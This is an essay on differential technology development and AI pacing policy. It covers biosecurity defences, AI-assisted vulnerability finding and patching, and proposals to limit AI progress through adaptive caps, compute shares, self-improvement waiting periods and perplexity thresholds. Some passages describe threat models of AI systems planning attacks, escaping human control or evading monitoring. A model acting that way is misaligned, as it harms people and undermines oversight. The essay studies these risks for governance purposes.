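Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into advice for governments and funders. They look at how technologies affect each other and whether a different order of arrival would be safer, whereas most efforts to make innovation responsible look at one technology at a time. Their model is clean energy, which governments have supported partly because it reduces the harm from fossil fuels.

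*Differential Technology Development* distinguishes technologies that raise risk from three types that lower it. Most of the examples in the table come from Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors.

| Type | What it does | Example in energy | Example in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power stations | Making viruses easier to spread |
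| Safety | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Capturing a power station's carbon | Building weak points into an altered virus |
| Defensive | Limits the harm without changing the risky technology | Sea walls | A vaccine against a whole family of viruses |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | Animal vaccines that don't spread by themselves |

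Safety technologies often work badly if they arrive late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. Sandberg reports that military officers resented the locks, that their use lagged for years, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

Under this policy, funders would pay for protective research before the danger is urgent, including work too dull to attract money otherwise. Regulators might hold back a risky product until the safeguard against it is ready. Desktop DNA printers, for example, ought to arrive after reliable screening. Sandbrink and colleagues think the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. They present it as one way to generate options, which governments would then weigh against their other priorities.

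Preparing defences first works only if people can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that didn't reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it, and American engineers then used his book to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy.

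Funders also have to be able to speed up the protective technology. They could with solar panels, because the price falls by about 20% each time the total quantity shipped doubles, and by nearly 90% after a thousandfold increase. Governments that bought expensive early panels therefore made panels cheap sooner. For a defence that improves with production, early orders may matter as much as research grants.

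Defences have a political advantage because not everyone has to agree to them. Suppose ten funders consider a good project, and each has an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If they decide independently, there is still an 89% chance that at least one will fund it. But this advantage applies more to inventing a defence than to using it. For example, one foundation can pay to design a better air filter but can't install it in every school.

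Large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, would break most of the encryption now in use. Mathematicians have had years of warning, and in August 2024 the American standards agency published its first standards for encryption meant to resist such machines. The defence was therefore available before the attack was possible, but companies and governments still have to replace the old encryption in a vast number of systems. Meanwhile, a spy can copy encrypted files today and read them once a large quantum computer exists.

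### Defence without central authority

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has done the most to popularise a version of this idea. Fortune (2023) describes his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated his position as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to build defences quickly, preferably ones that nobody has to be in charge of.

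Buterin gives a political reason for this preference. When attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe until someone offers to protect them, and the protector may then hold power permanently. Governments can also be the source of the danger. He mentions the disputed theory that government-funded virus research started the COVID-19 pandemic, and the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the disease spread through the air.

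He illustrates the alternative with a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and public data reveal outbreaks early, most buildings already filter their air, and a software update lets pocket testers detect the new virus. Any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people follow simple advice about masks and staying at home, and the disease disappears in two months without anyone being forced to do anything.

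An example with invented numbers shows how much this depends on coverage. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others on average. If filters prevent 40% of infections, the average falls to 1.8. If 60% of people also take precautions that prevent three quarters of the infections they would otherwise cause, it falls to 0.99, and the outbreak slowly shrinks. If only 50% of people take those precautions, it is 1.13, and the outbreak keeps growing. Without the filters, the average would be 1.65 even with 60% taking precautions, so voluntary defence at that level works here only because the filters are already installed.

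Buterin, the best-known advocate of building defences quickly, says the most compelling criticism came from people worried about AI. They argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to build defences, so governments would have to slow dangerous technology as well as speed up defences. He largely accepted the point and suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do and, if that wasn't enough, giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He regards both as stopgaps, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

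Buterin is more optimistic about defence once AI becomes powerful. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) discusses a widely read scenario in which AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. In the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin objects that a society with such abilities would also have much better protection against disease, and that the scenario gives only one side the benefit of AI.

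This is a good objection to a scenario in which defenders don't improve their defences. But knowing how to make a defence is different from having it in place, and the attacker chooses when to attack. Even after COVID-19 had killed millions of people, most governments didn't refit their buildings or stockpile protection on nearly the scale Buterin describes. A powerful AI could design an excellent air filter in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make hundreds of millions of them.

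### What counts as a defence

It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Nielsen gives the example of nuclear missiles that would survive an enemy's first attack. They could destroy a country, but their purpose is to deter attacks. A good missile shield, though it seems purely protective, may make a country more willing to strike first because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Its rivals might even attack before the shield was finished.

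Vaccines are a clearer case, though Nielsen notes that an army could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease. Surveillance is less clear, since Bostrom listed it in 2002 among technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. A defence also protects whatever it is applied to, including harmful systems. Methods that make an AI system hard to manipulate would help a hospital and equally help a dictator who used AI to monitor his citizens.

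Nielsen still thinks the category is often clear enough to use for existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, but much less clear for predictions about the distant effects of new ones. He recommends that independent people keep re-evaluating which projects belong in it. That advice is sensible for a funder that can change its grants each year, but less helpful for research that others can copy as soon as it is published.

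The same AI model can also be used for both attack and defence. A model that finds a flaw in a web browser has done most of the work needed either to repair it or to exploit it. In such cases, whether the model helps attackers or defenders more depends on who gets it first and how they use the time before others have it.

Good protection can also make people less careful. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled much of the benefit. Later researchers have generally found a smaller effect. For irreversible steps, however, the whole safety benefit could be cancelled. Suppose a company is willing to launch an AI system once it thinks the risk of disaster is down to 10%. A new defence that halves the risk will make the company launch sooner, but still at 10%. People get the benefits of the technology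 earlier but are no safer at launch. To make the launch safer, someone would have to lower the acceptable risk as the defences improved.

### Whether every defence has to hold

Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt to frontier AI, doubt that defence could be enough, even if everyone agreed on what counts as defence. They expect that if companies keep developing AI, advanced abilities will reach terrorists and other reckless groups. Some of those people can't be deterred because they don't mind dying. Defenders would therefore have to block every weapon of mass destruction that AI might help someone build, including new ones as they appeared. Barnett and Scher call this a very strong requirement, and expect biological weapons in particular to be much easier to make than to stop.

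If there are five kinds of attack and the defences against each have an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59%.

But an attacker usually has to get past several defences. Someone who wanted to start a pandemic might have to obtain DNA despite screening, grow the virus without being noticed, release it into buildings with filtered air, and keep it spreading after doctors had detected it and begun vaccinating. If there are five such barriers and each stops half of the attempts that reach it, about 3% of attempts succeed. If five kinds of attack each face barriers like these, and someone tries each kind once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 15%.

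Several mediocre defences can do better than one good one, provided that they fail for different reasons. That condition is doubtful, because a skilled attacker, or an AI system planning the attack, would look for a method that avoided several barriers at once. Even an attack with a 3% chance of success will probably succeed at least once in a few dozen tries. Partial protection is still valuable when a failure would cause a limited disaster, but much less so against a superintelligence that could keep trying until it won.

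Barnett and Scher also discuss ways to improve the odds. Governments could control the supply of dangerous materials, for example by monitoring orders for synthetic DNA at fairly low cost. They could also use AI systems to monitor for signs of an attack, then delete the data the systems had processed to protect privacy. These measures would require more government involvement than Buterin would like, although he too supports some central control of computing hardware.

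### Vaccines, clean air and early detection

COVID-19 is the best test so far of how quickly people can produce a defence against a new danger. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020.

| Stage | Date | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle on a vaccine design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives it | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
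| Large trial begins | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| Britain authorises a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech | 2 December 2020 | 326 |

Designing the vaccine took less than 1% of the time because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which part of the virus to target. Testing and manufacturing took most of the remaining 324 days.

Delivery was slower still. A year after the British authorisation, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines had prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year of use, and that earlier delivery to poorer countries would have prevented many more.

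In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, set a goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The G7 governments endorsed it. Under the plan, researchers would develop prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses in advance, then adapt the nearest one to the new threat. In February 2025, Uganda began a vaccine trial four days after declaring an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, because a candidate vaccine already existed. However, a deliberately engineered virus might not resemble any virus that researchers had prepared for.

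Even 100 days is a long time in a fast outbreak. If infections double every week, they grow about 20,000-fold in that time, so five cases become 100,000. If cleaner air and other precautions slow the doubling time to two weeks, they grow only about 140-fold, and five cases become 700. Defences that work from the first day therefore make later ones far more effective.

The main argument for clean indoor air is that filters, better ventilation and some kinds of ultraviolet light act on nearly any airborne germ, so defenders don't have to know in advance which one an attacker will choose. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, an essay on why biological attack is easier than defence, recommends such broad protections alongside faster reviews of vaccines and tighter screening of DNA orders. An American engineering society published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings in 2023, but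 it is binding only where a government or building owner adopts it. Most building codes are still designed mainly for comfort and odour control.

Early detection similarly gives people more time to respond. Laboratories can already find known viruses in sewage, and newer methods read all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a virus nobody was looking for. If infections double every week, a system that detects an outbreak when one person in 1,000 has been infected gives over three weeks more warning than one that detects it at one in 100. But the pocket tester in Buterin's story, which can identify a new virus from a single breath, doesn't exist yet.

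Some governments have also cut back on defences. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million in total. Moderna had designed a vaccine of this type in two days. The American budget proposal for 2026 would have cut $361 million from BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop treatments for pandemics and biological attacks. These companies have few other customers until a disaster happens. Speeding up defence is easier to support in principle than slowing anything down, but it still needs funding every year.

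### Early access for software defenders

Computer security offers a more direct test, because AI companies can give defenders a powerful model before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In September, OpenAI similarly restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers.

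Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That April, a single release from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws found with the model.

But when Anthropic announced the programme, developers had repaired less than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Finding flaws had become much easier, while the rest of the process had barely changed. Someone still has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it, and get users to install it. Mozilla has paid engineers and a browser that updates itself, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who may receive more reports than they can read.

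Publishing a repair also creates a danger for everyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a serious flaw in Windows. Many users still hadn't installed the repair 59 days later, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

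Buterin proposes making the owners of computers and other equipment partly liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give owners a reason to install fixes promptly without inspections by a central authority. The threat of liability would probably work better on a bank than on a small clinic with old equipment and no security staff.

### How long the head start lasts

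The defenders' advantage ends when attackers get a model of similar ability. Attackers could steal one or get help from a company's model, but it is easiest to estimate when this will happen by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a newer estimate for hacking.

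| What was compared | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, earlier estimate | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability, from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

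AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed and, according to The Decoder, warned that defenders would have less time to prepare. The October figure is slightly higher, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Based on AISI's figures, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview at hacking between August and November 2026.

An average may also obscure the abilities that matter most. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. The Decoder reports that it couldn't complete the hardest stages of turning browser flaws into working attacks. Defenders may therefore have longer to prepare for the most sophisticated attacks than for ordinary ones. But the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with the attacks it was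 capable of.

Repairs often take longer than this. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the developer 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations then took about 55 days to install half of the available repairs for flaws that attackers were known to be using. The table combines these figures, on the assumption that defenders find the flaw on the first day and that, once a repair exists, half of the computers still unrepaired are repaired every 55 days.

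| Head start | Still vulnerable if the repair takes 90 days | If it takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 67% | 31% |
| 6 months | 31% | 15% |
| 7 months | 21% | 10% |
| 10 months | 7% | 3% |

With a four-month head start, two thirds of the computers are still vulnerable when attackers catch up. Three more months would reduce that share to about a fifth. Alternatively, repairing the flaw in 30 days instead of 90 would reduce it to just under a third. The figures for long head starts are too optimistic because some owners never install repairs. Verizon found that about 8% of these flaws were still open after a year, whereas the formula predicts 1%.

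### When a head start is enough

An average also hides large differences in coverage. A browser that updates itself may be safe on most computers within days of a fix, but a pump controller in a waterworks may go unfixed for years because nobody can switch it off. If attackers need only one way into a power grid, the owner who is slowest to fix equipment matters more than the average one. But defenders can stop a disease without protecting everyone, as long as each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

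A software repair costs almost nothing to copy, whereas each person needs a separate dose of vaccine, and a virus copies itself for free. This is probably the best reason to expect defence to do better in computing than in biology. Software defenders can also search their own source code for flaws before they release a program. If both sides use equally good models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who search first can fix most of the flaws that attackers would have found.

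In both fields, the cheapest defences over the long run are those that stop a whole class of attacks. Clean air does this for airborne diseases. In software, Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of their serious security flaws to mistakes in handling memory, which newer programming languages largely prevent. Buterin also recommends formal verification, mathematically proving that a program does what it should. Rewriting the world's old software in these ways would take far longer than seven months, though AI systems could do much of the work.

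Until then, defenders have to start again whenever a better model reveals flaws that the last one missed. Suppose each new model reveals the same number of flaws, a repair takes 90 days, and owners install it at the rate in the table. If a new model arrives every eight months, the backlog at each arrival is about 15% of the flaws that one model reveals. The backlog is 85% if models arrive every four months, and more than 200% if they arrive every two months. AI could speed up repairs as well as discoveries. But if repair and installation became twice as fast and new models also arrived twice as often, the backlog would stay the same.

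## How a speed limit would be set

Software defenders would face a much smaller backlog of unrepaired flaws if new AI models arrived every eight months instead of every four. A speed limit, which caps how much people may scale up a technology in a given period, is one way to lengthen the interval. Whoever sets the limit has to choose what to measure, where the cap should start and what evidence would justify changing it.

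### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful. People gradually learn whether it is harmful. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as years pass without a disaster.

They also find, more surprisingly, that if the possible damage from a technology is proportional to its productivity, faster economic growth from the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

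Some invented figures show why. Delaying adoption by a year means giving up one year's gain, which is modest while the technology is new. Adopting too early risks permanent damage that grows along with the technology. If people discount the future at 5% a year and the damage grows at 1% a year, the total loss is worth 25 times the first year's damage. If the damage grows at 3%, the total is worth 50 times the first year's damage. Waiting a year then protects people from twice the loss, while the gain they give up is about the same. This depends on the damage growing with the technology. If a disaster would do the same harm however productive the technology became, a more powerful technology would normally be worth adopting sooner.

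### Scale and time

Some dangers appear only when people use a technology, as Wildavsky argued. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, therefore let people learn both by waiting and by doing. Their model has two dimensions: time, which passes whatever anyone does, and scale, which is how far a firm has developed or deployed the technology. The firm may learn as time passes and learn more as it scales up.

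In the model, scale can never go down, so if the technology turns out to be harmful, the firm can stop expanding it but can't withdraw what it has already deployed. This assumption describes gene drives and published model weights well, but not products that a company can switch off.

The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. A side effect might appear only after many patients have taken a drug for several years, so neither a large, short trial nor a small, long one would reveal it. New information can also change the meaning of old results. A good record at small scale is less reassuring once people discover that the danger begins only at large scale.

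The firm in the model is too eager, either because other people bear some of the harm or because it would receive an outsized share of the gains. It knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator, but the regulator can't tell how much more the firm knows or how eager it is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit rather than a tax on the technology or a permanent maximum. The regulator caps scale at each date based on what it has learned by then. The firm can choose any scale below the cap without paying anything, but the penalty for exceeding it is unlimited.

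### A cap that moves with evidence

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. At scale L, it is worth 10L a year if safe and does L² of harm a year if dangerous. Each year, a dangerous technology has a 50% chance of producing an unmistakable warning, and a safe one never produces any. All later years together matter eight times as much as the present one.

Let p be the current chance that the technology is dangerous. A slightly higher cap brings 10(1 − p) of extra benefit this year for each unit of scale. It also adds 2pL of expected harm this year. If a warning then arrives, the extra scale is permanent, which adds ½ × 8 × 2pL, or 8pL. If no warning arrives, the regulator would have raised the cap next year anyway, so nothing else changes. The best cap is where the benefit equals the harm:

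10(1 − p) = 10pL, so L = (1 − p)/p

| Evidence so far | Chance of danger | Best cap | Best cap if people could reverse the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4 | 20 |
| One year without a warning | 11% | 8 | 40 |
| Two years | 6% | 16 | 80 |
| Three years | 3% | 32 | 160 |
| A warning | 100% | Stays where it is | 0 |

The cap doubles with each year without a warning, but irreversibility keeps it at a fifth of what it would otherwise be. If the warning comes when the scale is 8, people have to live with 64 units of harm a year, compared with 1,600 at a scale of 40.

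If no warning could appear, the regulator would have nothing to wait for and should set the cap at 20 from the start. If warnings were more likely at larger scale, it should set the cap somewhat above 4 to learn more. These cases reflect the argument between people who want to study a technology first and people who want to learn by using it. The best cap depends on which kind of learning is available.

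### What the theorems prove

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should set the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. No other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case across everything the firm might know or want.

If the firm has no extra knowledge, the regulator can't do better than steering the technology directly. If the firm does know more, it may stop below the cap. Because the firm is more eager than society, anything that persuades it to slow down would also persuade society. In the example, a firm that bore only a tenth of the harm would want to start at a scale of 40, so the cap would hold it to 4. If the firm privately discovered that the chance of danger was 80%, it would want only 2.5, which is still more than society would want but better than 4. The regulator wouldn't have to find out what the firm had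 discovered.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with this worst-case guarantee, the adaptive cap is the only one the regulator would never want to replace later, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This matters because a firm that expects a rule to change may act now to influence the change. A regulator could add some charges or payments below the cap and keep the guarantee, but at some point it would do better by changing them. A rule the regulator has no reason to replace is useful in politics, where one government can rarely bind the next.

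The results apply to repair as well as learning, so they also hold if people can make a dangerous technology safe over time, provided that this doesn't get easier as the scale grows.

These results depend on demanding assumptions. There is only one firm, and the regulator can see the scale exactly and impose a penalty that the firm would not risk. The firm and the regulator also agree about which outcomes are good, and differ only in how much weight they give to the gains and the harm.

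Most importantly, the theorems assume that the regulator wants what is best for society. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead of a rival country could follow them and still set a cap that suited its own aims. Someone also has to define "scale", which for AI might mean computing power, ability, the number of users, or the amount of research AI systems do themselves.

### Regulating shares of computing power

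Computing power is easier to measure than an AI model's ability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more able. At what he calls full speed, capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%. At that speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts.

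The danger is a permanent loss of human control. Some of it builds up each month that people run a model of a given ability, and some comes with each increase in ability, however long the increase takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. The regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months or delaying any advance by more than 12 months.

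With that budget, the company can take computing power from customers and give it to safety research, especially early on. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts out smaller. Either way, it removes nearly half of the accumulated hazard. Early safety work is better because it protects people from then on, and because customers lose less while the models are still relatively weak.

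All the capability advances still arrive on their original dates. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. On these figures, a company could get most of the available safety without slowing capability research.

One reason is that, in the model, capability research responds only weakly to computing power. Halving its share of computing power slows progress by about 30%. To halve the speed, the company would have to cut the share from 50% to 12.5%. Slower research also means that the monthly danger accumulates for longer.

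But who should give up computing power for safety depends on what happens after the 18 months. If customers could immediately use the computing power that capability research no longer needed, they would lose a lot from a late finish, so it is better to take the extra safety computing from them. If they would end up with less than 63.5% of the total, it is better to take some from capability research too. The choice also depends on the company's starting position. Gan cites one AI company whose 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its computing costs going to uses other than serving paying customers. A company like that should slow its capability research, even if customers could later use all the computing power this research freed.

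Nobody knows how productive safety research will be, so Gan also compared fixed shares chosen before and after this is known. Committing early was only slightly worse in most of the cases he tested. The disadvantage was larger when safety work also made models more capable, because the regulator then didn't know how large a rule's downsides would be. Slowing capability research becomes more attractive if a lot of safety progress would happen without extra computing power, since slowing gives that progress more time.

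The starting risks of 75% and 25% are assumptions rather than estimates. With a starting risk of 75%, the recommended rule still ends in catastrophe about half the time, which is a good reason to question the 11.5% budget. A regulator would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is much harder than counting chips.

### From a letter to a timetable

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,386 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

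This was a request to keep open the option of slowing down, since people can't choose a slower pace later if nobody has built the means to enforce one. It resembled Barnett and Scher's request for an Off Switch but was much easier to sign because it committed nobody to a limit. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added a warning that the effort would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

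In September, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them. He now thinks "an extra year or two" of work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom argues for a late pause on much the same grounds.

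Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which needed nobody else's agreement. Amodei also suggested an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles, and thought such a speed limit was barely possible.

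*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most capable models. According to the fullest account of the details, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before release. The assessments would therefore cover the stages of AI development that outsiders find hardest to see.

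Amodei described two ways a law could slow the development of the most capable models. It could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or forbid them to train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. He prefers the limit on ability, with a government agency setting the levels. Better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed limit on computing power, but officials can count chips more reliably than test ability. A law might reasonably use computing power to decide which models need testing, and ability to decide which of them may go ahead.

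### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei proposes a waiting period for recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a significantly more powerful model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. He compares the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

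In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

The table shows how much a waiting period could slow a company down if each generation of AI has to help build the next. It assumes that the company makes no progress on the next model while it waits.

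| Waiting period | Most generations possible in a year | Slowdown if a generation otherwise takes 4 months | Slowdown if it otherwise takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 10% | 32% |
| 60 days | 6 | 33% | 67% |
| 90 days | 4 | 43% | 75% |

This rule is attractive because it slows a company most when self-improvement is fastest. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete no more than about four generations a year, however quickly its AI worked. The true slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

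The rule also doesn't limit the size of each step, so a company might respond with fewer, larger improvements, which is the opposite of what supporters of gradual change want. Or it might make a series of improvements that are each too small to count as "significantly more powerful".

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day rule is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Fourteen days for each would add 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, which is at least in the range of his extra year or two. Häggström would not be satisfied with that either, and compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to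 stop the car rather than slow down a little.

Both versions of the waiting period normally end after a set number of days, regardless of what anyone has learned. Waiting helps only if people use the time to learn something or fix something, so the rule's value depends on what safety staff can do with the new model before their colleagues start using it. Two weeks is enough for a lot of automated testing, but not for a long laboratory trial of the kind Anthropic supported in biology.

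### The postponed training run

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident prompted it. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

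According to UA.News, the company used the delay to move dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for part of the delay. Unlike the 14-day rule, the postponement ends only when somebody judges that the safeguards are good enough, so it is closer to a limit that depends on evidence.

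That somebody is Anthropic, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when the training starts. It adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October document for investors, so the announcement was less new than it looked. The earlier mention makes the delay easier to believe, since a false statement in such a document carries legal risks, but it doesn't show that the safeguards improved.

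The same objection applies to the 14-day rule, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. This matters in light of Gan's results, because if safety work also makes models more capable, a company could follow the rule and still slow down less than outsiders expected.

Embedded evaluators might solve part of the problem. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can therefore measure something close to the speed of progress if a company gives them access. However, Anthropic invited METR, and a regulator would need access to companies that had not invited outside evaluators.

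### A limit on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published "People must remain in control of the future". They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that they therefore want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence can become. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

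Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

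They want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If only ten tokens are possible and equally likely, its perplexity is 10, so a lower number is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gave the figures as logarithms, which the third column converts to perplexities, assuming natural logarithms.

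| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki fears that AI may soon, perhaps in 2027, start improving pretraining as suddenly as it began solving open problems in mathematics, and that safety research won't keep up. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and on exactly what they must achieve before going past it. One such requirement could be a better way of monitoring models than reading their chains of thought.

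Pachocki's proposal is the closest of these to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap, because evidence would raise the limit. It is also the least complete. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no initial limit and no date.

### Comparing one company's models with another's

A limit that applies to all companies requires a measure that can be compared across them, and perplexity scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Companies train their models on different data, test them on different text, and split text into tokens differently. Log-perplexity is the total prediction error divided by the number of tokens, so how a company splits the text can change the score even when the predictions are equally good.

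Suppose two models predict the same passage with a total error of 240. One splits the passage into 300 tokens and scores 0.80, while the other splits it into 270 and scores 0.89. The difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but neither model is better than the other. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would solve this problem.

The choice of test text is harder to fix. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders generally can't use to check them. A model that had seen similar code in training would also do unusually well. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026), Microsoft has made a first comparison by testing one of its models on OpenAI's dataset, where it scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be reasonable for evaluators to start by testing every company's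 models on text that none of the companies had seen. They would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly.

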